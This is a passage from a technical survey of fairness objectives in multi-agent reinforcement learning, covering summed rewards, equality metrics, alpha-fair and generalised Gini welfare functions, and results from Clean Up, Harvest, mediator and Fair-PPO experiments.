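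To get equal weights, d’Aspremont and Mongin follow Mongin (1994) in requiring one rule that applies to many possible sets of utility functions, and then add anonymity. Together, these conditions yield the plain sum. But anonymity, like the earlier argument that the total treats agents alike, presupposes that returns mean the same for every agent, so the proof makes this assumption explicit but still relies on it. d’Aspremont and Mongin also show that, once the ranking depends only on utilities, the observer's independence axiom is equivalent to the invariance that goes with common units. They concede that this invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for comparing gains across individuals.

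A related objection, which philosophers and economists have debated for decades, is that the numbers in the sum represent choices under risk and nothing shows that they measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers attempts to answer it with the formal theory of measurement. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond by strengthening the theorem's assumptions so that its conclusion has a utilitarian meaning. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantity, independent of these utilities, that they could fail to match. None of these answers would supply the weights for Clean Up, where the code sets the scale of each reward.

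### The equality metric needs a zero

Using the equality metric requires more assumptions about rewards than using the total, because adding the same constant to every return can change which outcome is more equal. Under the 2017 formula, (4, 8) has an equality of 0.83 and (1, 3) has 0.75, so the first is more equal. Adding 10 to every return gives (14, 18) and (11, 13), with equalities of 0.94 and 0.96, so the second is now more equal. The totals change from 12 and 4 to 32 and 24, keeping the same order and the same gap.

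A bonus of 0.01 per step for staying in the game adds 10 to every agent's return over 1,000 steps. If episodes have a fixed length and no agent can affect the bonus, it doesn't change any agent's best policy or which outcomes count as efficient, but it does change how equal the agents' returns appear.

The metric therefore needs a common unit and a meaningful zero, such as no apples eaten. Lee and colleagues' index, the total multiplied by equality, needs only common units and aligned zeros, because multiplying by the total cancels the division by the total in the equality metric. For (4, 8) and (1, 3), this index is 10 and 3 before the bonus and 30 and 23 after it.

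### Where a common unit could come from

Rewards are easiest to add when all agents have the same reward function. Mohamed and colleagues specify this for most of their experiments, where each agent's reward depends on its own observation, action and next observation, arranged from its own position. The sum of such rewards has a clear meaning, such as apples eaten minus penalties in Commons Harvest. But an apple may not do as much good for an agent that has eaten 500 as for one that has eaten none, which is a reason to consider rules other than the sum.

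Money is a common unit when the agents actually receive it, as when several trading programs work for one firm. It works less well as a measure of other things. Shilov and colleagues discuss traffic control with road tolls, where engineers convert each driver's delay into money at the rate the driver would pay to avoid it, usually without accounting for income. A wealthy driver may pay more than a poor one to save ten minutes, so a sum in money can favour the wealthy driver. Adding up minutes avoids this, since everyone has 24 hours in a day, but ten minutes may still matter more to a driver on the way to hospital.

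Sometimes the designer decides which comparisons between agents' rewards to make. In one traffic example, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share a final stretch with a fast road and a slow one. If only units of delay are comparable, the designer minimises the sum of delays, and it makes no difference who gets the fast road. If levels are comparable too, the designer may compensate the long-distance commuters for the time they have already lost. A designer who considers the delays incomparable, perhaps because the long-distance commuters chose bigger houses over shorter journeys, can maximise the product of the times commuters save compared with uncontrolled traffic.

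The same paper treats irrigation as a case where farmers' benefits can't be compared, because crops, soils and rainfall differ too much. Suppose farmer i gets a benefit of qᵢ from each unit of water. Maximising the sum of benefits would give all the water to the farmer with the highest qᵢ, so a measurement error could give it all to the wrong farmer. Maximising the product of benefits, each raised to the power of that farmer's water rights, divides the water in proportion to those rights whatever the values of qᵢ. The regulator doesn't have to measure these values, and farmers gain nothing by exaggerating them, whereas under a sum they could get more water by doing so. This matters for learning agents with different owners. Mohamed and colleagues observe, for example, that makers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their vehicles' objectives to one another.

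A researcher might reply that none of this applies to simulations. In Clean Up, the designers choose the rewards, the agents don't need the apples, and a total of 1,530 is a count of apples. This is a good defence of total reward as a benchmark score, because counting apples doesn't require a theory of welfare, and a group that collects more of them has solved the game better in an obvious sense.

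But under this defence, a higher total doesn't show that a group is better off or that its agents are treated fairly, and papers on social dilemmas often describe their results in those terms. The defence also fails when the sum is no longer a count of anything. In the beam version of Commons Harvest, the total depends on the designer's choice to make the penalty for a hit equal to 50 apples, and a penalty of 5 might have ranked the same groups differently. Because these numbers are chosen, a researcher can at least recompute the totals with other numbers. The gap between the groups in seven-agent Clean Up would hold up well under this test. The benevolent group's total of 2,609 would fall below the inequity-averse group's only if apples eaten by the two poorest agents counted about seven times as much as the others'.

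### Agents that value the same thing differently

Mohamed and colleagues tested differing reward functions in Clean Up by giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 for each apple and the other three a reward of 1. All the learners kept the settings chosen for agents with identical rewards.

The measures recommend very different divisions here. Suppose the group harvests 800 apples and could divide them in any way.

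| Division | Apples per agent (high-value, others) | Returns (high-value, others) | Total | Geometric mean | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the high-value agents | 400, 0 | 800, 0 | **1,600** | 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal apples | 160, 160 | 320, 160 | 1,120 | **211** | 0.83 |
| Equal returns | 100, 200 | 200, 200 | 1,000 | 200 | **1** |

Maximising the total would make the three low-value agents do the cleaning, while maximising equality would give them twice as many apples as the others. The geometric mean is highest when everyone eats the same amount, whatever values the programmer assigned.

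In the experiment, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others under every learning method, so they ended with about twice the return. This held even when agents could observe everyone's true rewards. The low-value agents did slightly more of the cleaning in that case, but the results varied too much between seeds to count this as an effect.

Agents that judged others' apples by their own values shared more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. Among benevolent agents, the poorest got 101 when agents estimated others' rewards and 1 when they observed them. The figures were 224 and 117 for inequity-averse agents and 121 and 16 for fixed-ratio agents. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a fair test needs agents that respond to the difference when they can see it, for instance because they have a strong penalty on being ahead. The settings carried over from the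 earlier experiments did not include such a penalty, so the results do not show that information about others' values is useless.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that comparing raw rewards can do harm. In their version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 for each apple and five got 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents for being behind, and they stopped moving while the others collected the apples. A different fairness term penalised departures from an equal ratio between an agent's reward and the others' average. With that term, the low-reward agents seem to have aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, which can narrow the gap by removing richer agents from play.

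Their remedy places each agent within its own range before comparing it with others. If eᵢ is a running measure of agent i's recent rewards, the comparison uses

(eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to that prisoner's sentence in every outcome. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three, so the victim appears better off when the raw sentences are compared. After rescaling, the betrayer gets 1 and the victim 0, while mutual cooperation gives each 0.67.

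In Harvest, agents with the rescaled measures cooperated more and the targeted attacks disappeared. In Coins, where two agents should each collect only coins of their own colour, inequity-averse agents with the rescaled measures learned to do so, while agents trained only on their own rewards took coins of either colour and ended with average returns near zero. Demir and colleagues also made two other changes. Agents learned how others were doing only from those they could see, and they set the weight on the fairness term by hand for each type of agent. For inequity aversion in Coins, the weight was 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one. The experiments therefore show that the combined changes work, but not how much of the improvement came from rescaling.

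Rescaling by range makes the comparison unaffected by each agent's units and zero point, but it violates the independence condition. Suppose a designer divides each agent's return by that agent's range and adds the results. If the group can reach (0, 0), (6, 1) and (3, 3), the ranges are 6 and 3, and (3, 3) beats (6, 1) by 1.5 to 1.33. If (0, 12) also becomes feasible, the second agent's range grows to 12, and (6, 1) beats (3, 3) by 1.08 to 0.75, although neither outcome has changed. In training, the range also depends on what an agent has experienced so far, although Demir and colleagues found that the range settled quickly.

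Dividing by range also assumes that differences in reward scale don't reflect real differences in how much agents benefit. In Harvest, it treats equal numbers of apples as roughly fair, even though the high-reward agents then earn three times as much. That is sensible if the 0.5 and 1.5 are arbitrary, since equal returns would require giving the low-reward agents three times as many apples for no reason. But if the 0.5 represents a robot whose faulty battery stores only a third as much energy per charge as the others, rescaling hides that robot's energy shortage.

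## Which objectives weigh total reward against its distribution?

Two families of objectives let a designer choose how much total reward a group should give up to help its poorest members. The α-fair family gives an extra unit of reward more weight the less its recipient already has, while generalised Gini functions give it more weight the lower its recipient ranks by return in the group. Both families range from maximising total reward to maximising the lowest return.

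### The α-fair family

Network engineers developed α-fairness to divide bandwidth among users. The objective applies the function

U_α(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and ln x if α = 1

to each agent's return x and adds up the results. With α = 0 this is total reward. With α = 1 it is the sum of the logarithms, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. As α grows, the ranking approaches that of the lowest return.

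The objective weights a small gain for an agent with return x by the slope of U_α at x, which is x^(−α). In the outcome (12, 1), a small gain for the second agent therefore counts 12^α times as much as an equal gain for the first, or 12 times at α = 1 and 144 times at α = 2.

The table applies the family to the earlier outcomes (12, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4). Each entry is the return that would give the same score as the outcome if both agents received it.

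| α | (12, 1) | (7, 3) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | **6.50** | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | **4.98** | 4.79 | 4.00 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 3.46 | **4.58** | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.85 | **4.20** | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 3.69 | **4.00** |
| Limit (lowest return) | 1.00 | 3.00 | **4.00** |

The best outcome changes from (12, 1) to (7, 3) at α ≈ 0.57, where 12^(1 − α) + 1 equals 7^(1 − α) + 3^(1 − α), and then to (4, 4) at α ≈ 2.63.

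The thresholds are similar for the seven-agent Clean Up groups of Mohamed and colleagues, if their average returns are treated as return vectors. The benevolent agents that observe true rewards score highest when α is below about 0.56, those that estimate rewards when it is between about 0.56 and 1.6, and the inequity-averse agents when it is higher. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 therefore changes the preferred group from one that harvests 2,609 apples to one that harvests 1,953.

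If all returns are positive, then for any finite α the objective rises whenever one agent's return rises and the others stay the same. Its maximum is therefore Pareto-efficient, by the same proof as for the total. An efficient outcome and one it dominates can have the same lowest return, so a designer who maximises the lowest return needs a tie-break. The designer can compare the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on, or add a small multiple of the total to the objective. With either tie-break, the maximum is efficient.

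A more serious objection to using the lowest return as the objective is that it can sacrifice large gains for small ones, even with a tie-break. It ranks (4, 4) above (1,000, 3.9), because no gain to the first agent can make up for a loss of 0.1 to the second. High values of α have nearly the same effect. At α = 5, a small gain for an agent with a return of 1 outweighs a loss almost 250,000 times as large for an agent with a return of 12.

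### Weights that depend on rank

A generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest, R₍₁₎, to highest, R₍ₙ₎, and computes

w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + wₙR₍ₙ₎

where no weight is negative and none is larger than the one before it. Equal weights give a multiple of the total, and putting all the weight on R₍₁₎ gives the lowest return. For two agents with weight w on the poorer and 1 − w on the richer, the best of the three outcomes is (12, 1) if w is below 5/7, (7, 3) if w is between 5/7 and 3/4, and (4, 4) if w is above 3/4.

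If every weight is positive, the maximum is Pareto-efficient, because a dominating return vector is at least as high in every sorted position and higher in at least one. If some weights are zero, an efficient outcome can tie with one it dominates, so a maximum may not be Pareto-efficient.

Some measures are generalised Gini functions even though their formulas don't look like it. One example is the total multiplied by the equality metric, which Lee and colleagues used. For n agents, multiplying out their formula gives weights proportional to 2n − 1, 2n − 3 and so on down to 1, from the poorest agent to the richest. With seven agents, a unit of reward for the poorest counts 13 times as much as a unit for the richest.

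Subtracting a penalty for inequality from the total can also produce such a function, but only if the penalty is small enough. For two agents with returns x and y, the objective x + y − k|x − y| gives weight 1 + k to the poorer agent and 1 − k to the richer. If k is above 1, the richer agent's weight is negative, and the objective ranks (4, 4) above (6, 4), even though (6, 4) is better for one agent and no worse for the other.

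Rank-based weights limit how much total reward the group can give up to help a poorer agent. With the seven-agent weights above, a gain of one unit for the poorest agent never justifies a loss of more than 13 units for the richest, as long as their ranks stay the same. The α-fair family has no such limit. But rank doesn't reflect the size of the gap between agents, so the poorer agent gets the same extra weight in (10, 9.9) as in (10, 0). Rank can also cause trouble in training, because noise can determine which of two agents with nearly equal returns gets the larger weight.

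### Where to put zero

A generalised Gini function can handle negative returns, and adding the same amount to every return doesn't change its rankings. The α-fair family needs a zero point and, for α of 1 or more, strictly positive returns, since a return of 0 gives a score of minus infinity. To avoid this, designers often add a constant to every return. A larger constant moves the objective closer to total reward.

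Adding a constant c to each agent's reward before multiplying gives (12 + c)(1 + c) for the first of the three outcomes above and (7 + c)(3 + c) for the second. The first product is larger whenever c is above 3. With the constant of 1 in the Nash welfare formula of Mohamed and colleagues, maximizing the product would still select (7, 3). With the combined constant of 6 that they used in Escape Room, it would select (12, 1), as maximizing the total does. This happens because ln(c + x) is close to ln c + x/c when c is large compared with x, and summing x/c over the agents gives the total divided by c.

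Adding 1 also replaces an infinite penalty for a zero return with a modest one. Raising one agent from 0 apples to 1 doubles the product, and so does raising another from 400 to 801. The added 1 makes the ranking depend on each agent's units, as noted earlier.

The zero point can even determine how much agents must care about each other to cooperate. Xu and colleagues analysed two-player dilemmas in which each player maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a times the logarithm of the other's. Mutual cooperation is then stable if

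a ≥ (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0, any positive weight a on the logarithm of the other player's payoff makes mutual cooperation stable, because exploiting the other player would reduce that logarithm to minus infinity. If every payoff is 1 higher, a must be at least 0.29, and if every payoff is 10 higher, at least 0.55. As the payoffs rise further, the minimum approaches 2/3, the same as when the objective uses payoffs instead of their logarithms. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change a selfish player's incentives, so cooperation seems easy to sustain at S = 0 only because of where zero was set. Mutual defection is also stable at S = 0, since a player that cooperated alone would get 0.

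### How agents learn from summed logarithms

To train on the sum of logarithms, an agent needs to know how a change in its policy affects

J = ln V₁ + ln V₂ + … + ln Vₙ

where Vⱼ is agent j's expected return from the start of the episode. Let θᵢ be the adjustable parameters of agent i's policy. By the chain rule, the gradient of ln Vⱼ is the gradient of Vⱼ divided by Vⱼ. The standard policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of Vⱼ with respect to θᵢ as

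∇Vⱼ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Aⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ ln πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) ]

Here Aⱼ is agent j's advantage when the agents take joint action aₜ in state sₜ. The last factor is the direction that makes agent i's own action more likely. Dividing by Vⱼ and adding up over the agents gives

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (A₁/V₁ + A₂/V₂ + … + Aₙ/Vₙ) ∇ ln πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) ]

The only difference from training on the total is the division by each agent's expected return, so the same gain or loss counts less for an agent with a higher expected return. Suppose an action at the start of an episode adds 1 to the return of an agent whose expected return is 2, and takes 3 from an agent whose expected return is 10. The total falls by 2, but the bracket is 1/2 − 3/10 = 0.2, so training makes the action more likely. For other values of α, the divisor is Vⱼ raised to the power α.

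The divisor is the return the agent expected at the start of the episode, not what it can still collect. An agent that has had bad luck by the middle of the episode therefore doesn't get extra weight for the rest of it.

Dividing by an agent's expected return causes problems when that return is close to zero. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* adds 0.1 to each expected return before dividing. An agent with an expected return of 0 then has about 100 times the weight of an agent with an expected return of 10 at α = 1, and about 1,000 times the weight at α = 1.5. Every agent's learning then depends on the weakest learner, and if that agent fails to explore, the updates become erratic. The paper reports that performance is considerably worse for α above 1 and that smaller policy updates only partly solve the problem.

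### Does taking turns count as fair?

The gradient above uses the welfare of expected returns. A designer could instead calculate welfare from the actual returns in each episode and average the results. Both methods give the same value for total reward, but for objectives that favour equality, the values can differ when agents take turns across episodes, as they do for the equality metric.

Suppose each episode is one round of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, where taking turns gives average returns of (4, 4) and constant cooperation gives (3, 3). Taking turns is better if the objective is the product of the average returns, which is 16 rather than 9, but cooperating is better if the objective is the product of the returns in each episode, which is 9 for cooperating and 0 for taking turns because one agent gets nothing.

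Both families of objectives are concave, so averaging return vectors before scoring them never lowers the score. The welfare of expected returns therefore credits agents for taking turns across episodes, while the expected welfare of single episodes does not.

Single-episode welfare is easier to train on, because the training program can give every agent the episode's welfare score as a reward at the end. This doesn't work for the welfare of expected returns, because how much an agent's getting nothing in one episode lowers welfare depends on what it gets in other episodes. The program must therefore keep an estimate of each agent's expected return, as the fair gradient does. The agents must also coordinate their turns. Without a shared signal, the best they can do using the same probability is to cooperate independently with probability 3/4, which gives them an average of only 3.25 each.

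The objectives in Xu and colleagues and in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* fall between these two. They calculate welfare from the agents' expected returns from each starting state, then average it over starting states. This lets luck during the episode average out, but not luck in the starting positions. Suppose that whichever of two agents starts nearer the apples gets 9 and the other gets 1, and that each is nearer half the time. Both average 5, but if welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, the objective is higher for a policy that gives each agent 4 from every start, because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1, even though both agents do worse on average.

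*Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, goes further and measures inequality at every time step, as the average squared difference between each agent's reward and the group's mean reward. If one of five agents eats an apple while the others eat nothing, this measure is 0.16, whichever agent eats it. Unless agents eat at the same moment, the penalty is therefore the same for a group that shares its apples equally and for one where a single agent eats them all. One of the paper's two methods leaves out this penalty but shared rewards about as evenly as the other. The even sharing probably came from agents adjusting their policies towards one another's, which happens in both methods.

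### What recent methods gave up

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time in a random order. Each update accounts for those already made in the same round and can change the policy only by a limited amount. In its idealised form, the method never lowers the α-fair objective, and any joint policy it converges to is a Nash equilibrium.

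This guarantee is limited. It concerns an equilibrium in which no agent can raise the group's objective by changing its policy alone, and such an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome. In the earlier stag hunt, both agents choosing B is an equilibrium, though they would double their returns if both chose A. An agent might also still be able to raise its own return by acting selfishly. The version used in experiments replaces the penalty in the proof with a fixed limit on each update.

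The experiments compared algorithms trained with α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with the same algorithms trained on total reward, in Clean Up and Commons Harvest with 500-step episodes. Higher values of α mostly produced more equal returns, without an obvious loss of apples. The exceptions were at α = 1.5, where one of the two algorithms had sudden large drops in Clean Up. In that game, Xu and colleagues' earlier method, which has no such guarantee, seemed to do better than the new one. The ranges in the plots show variation between successive points in training, not between separate training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

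In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) tried to raise the lowest return without changing the agents' selfish objectives. In their games, one agent leads in each round and the others respond to its choice. A separate learning program, the mediator, picks the leader. It tracks what each agent has earned so far, and can encourage fairness by letting a leader that acts fairly lead again. This incentive disappears near the end of an episode, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer reward between agents after the last round. The transfers add up to zero, so they don't change the total reward.

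The table shows what a leader and a follower get from one choice in the two-player games.

| Game | Selfish choice | Total | Fair choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3, −2) | 1 | (2, 1) | **3** |
| Chicken | (7, 2) | 9 | (6, 6) | **12** |
| Resource collection | (5, 1) | 6 | (4, 4) | **8** |

In Chicken, agents that took turns leading and always chose selfishly would each get 18 over the four rounds of an episode, while fair leaders would give everyone 24. Over five training runs, the mediator achieved the highest possible minimum reward in Chicken with both two and four agents, and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because even a fair leader gets more than its follower, so the mediator must also rotate the leader. If the same fair leader led every round, it would get 8 and its follower 4, while alternating fair leaders would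 get 6 each.

In these two-player games, the fair choice always had the higher total reward, so encouraging it didn't reduce the total. The games show that a mediator can give selfish agents a reason to act fairly, but they don't test how it handles a conflict between the total and the minimum reward. Testing that would require a game in which a leader chooses between rewards such as (10, 1) and (4, 4).

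La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead penalise differences between groups. Their method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The penalty combines the gap between two groups' average past returns with the gap between their average predicted returns. In one of their games, where agents grow and eat berries, half the agents can move only every second turn, and the penalty compares them with the faster half. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this detects whether the slower agents always get less. But it ignores inequality within a group, so a group with returns of 10 and 0 counts the same as one with 5 and 5.

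The formula subtracts the gap in past returns, but that gap is already fixed when the algorithm updates a policy, so subtracting it doesn't change the direction of the update. The gap could affect learning if the program also subtracted it from the agents' rewards.

La Malfa and colleagues also simulated a hospital where three learning agents direct patients, escorts and doctors. The penalty compares patients with and without mobility difficulties, so fairness concerns the people affected by the agents rather than the agents. The table includes two earlier methods, SOTO and FEN. SOTO gives each agent a selfish policy and another that maximises a welfare function (here α-fair with α = 1). FEN has each agent switch between an efficient policy and several fairer ones.

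| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on predictions | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on past returns | 68.69 | **5.31** |
| SOTO | **240.03** | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |

At its fairest setting, Fair-PPO treated 35 per cent fewer patients than plain PPO and reduced the gap by 22 per cent. The penalty may not explain that loss, because plain PPO's own results evidently vary a lot. In a second comparison, which separates patients by medical priority, plain PPO treated only 63.85 patients a day, while Fair-PPO with a penalty only on past returns treated 64.15. This version of Fair-PPO reduced the gap among low-priority patients from 8.10 to 7.44 and barely changed it among the others. This suggests a small gain in fairness without a drop in the number of patients treated.

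SOTO treated 3.5 times as many patients as Fair-PPO did at its fairest setting, though with a larger gap. A hospital can't choose between them on the gap alone, because patients with difficulty moving may be better off under SOTO even if other patients gain more. In the berry game, FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate until the berries ran out and had much lower average rewards.

SOTO did less well in three small games about sharing limited resources, where Dong and colleagues tested one version with a generalised Gini function and another with α-fairness. Both earned less total reward than agents that each learned from their own reward. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, two methods based on the lowest return failed to learn efficient behaviour. As with high values of α, concentrating on the worst-off agent may leave the group with too little to learn from.

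### When agents follow different objectives

All of these methods assume that the designer applies one welfare function to the whole group, but agents with different owners may not share one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) observed that most games used to study cooperation have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. Many real situations are bargaining problems, where there are several Pareto-efficient outcomes and the agents disagree about which to choose. They found that standard methods for training cooperative agents can fail in these games when the agents have learned different norms for choosing between the outcomes.

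Suppose one agent learned to maximise the total return and insists on (12, 1), while the other learned to maximise the lowest return and insists on (4, 4). Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, but if each agent punishes the other for refusing, both may end up with 0, which is less than either outcome would have given them. Requiring each agent to accept only Pareto-efficient outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee that the group reaches one.

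Stastny and colleagues addressed this by training agents that can follow more than one norm, which made cooperation considerably more common. But flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If the second agent will accept either (12, 1) or (4, 4), the first has a strong incentive to insist on (12, 1). An agent that refuses to adapt is harder to exploit, but two such agents can still fail to agree.

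Later work has mostly avoided the disagreement by choosing the objective centrally. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi argue that a trusted mediator always produces a decision, whereas self-interested agents may not agree on a leader. When their agents voted for leaders instead, results varied widely between runs because the agents often failed to reach a consensus. The mediator solves this only if every agent's owner accepts its welfare function, and the owners may disagree about that too.

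Dong and colleagues let agents decide whether to join a federation, whose members share their policies and adjust them towards a common one. In the three resource games, agents that stayed out earned less than members, which gives a selfish agent some reason to join. But the designers set the weights on total reward and equality, and an agent can only choose whether to join on those terms. The renegotiation step in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* leaves each player free to choose its own program. It could replace a breakdown at (0, 0) with an outcome both agents prefer, but (12, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4) would all qualify, so the agents would still need a way to choose among them.
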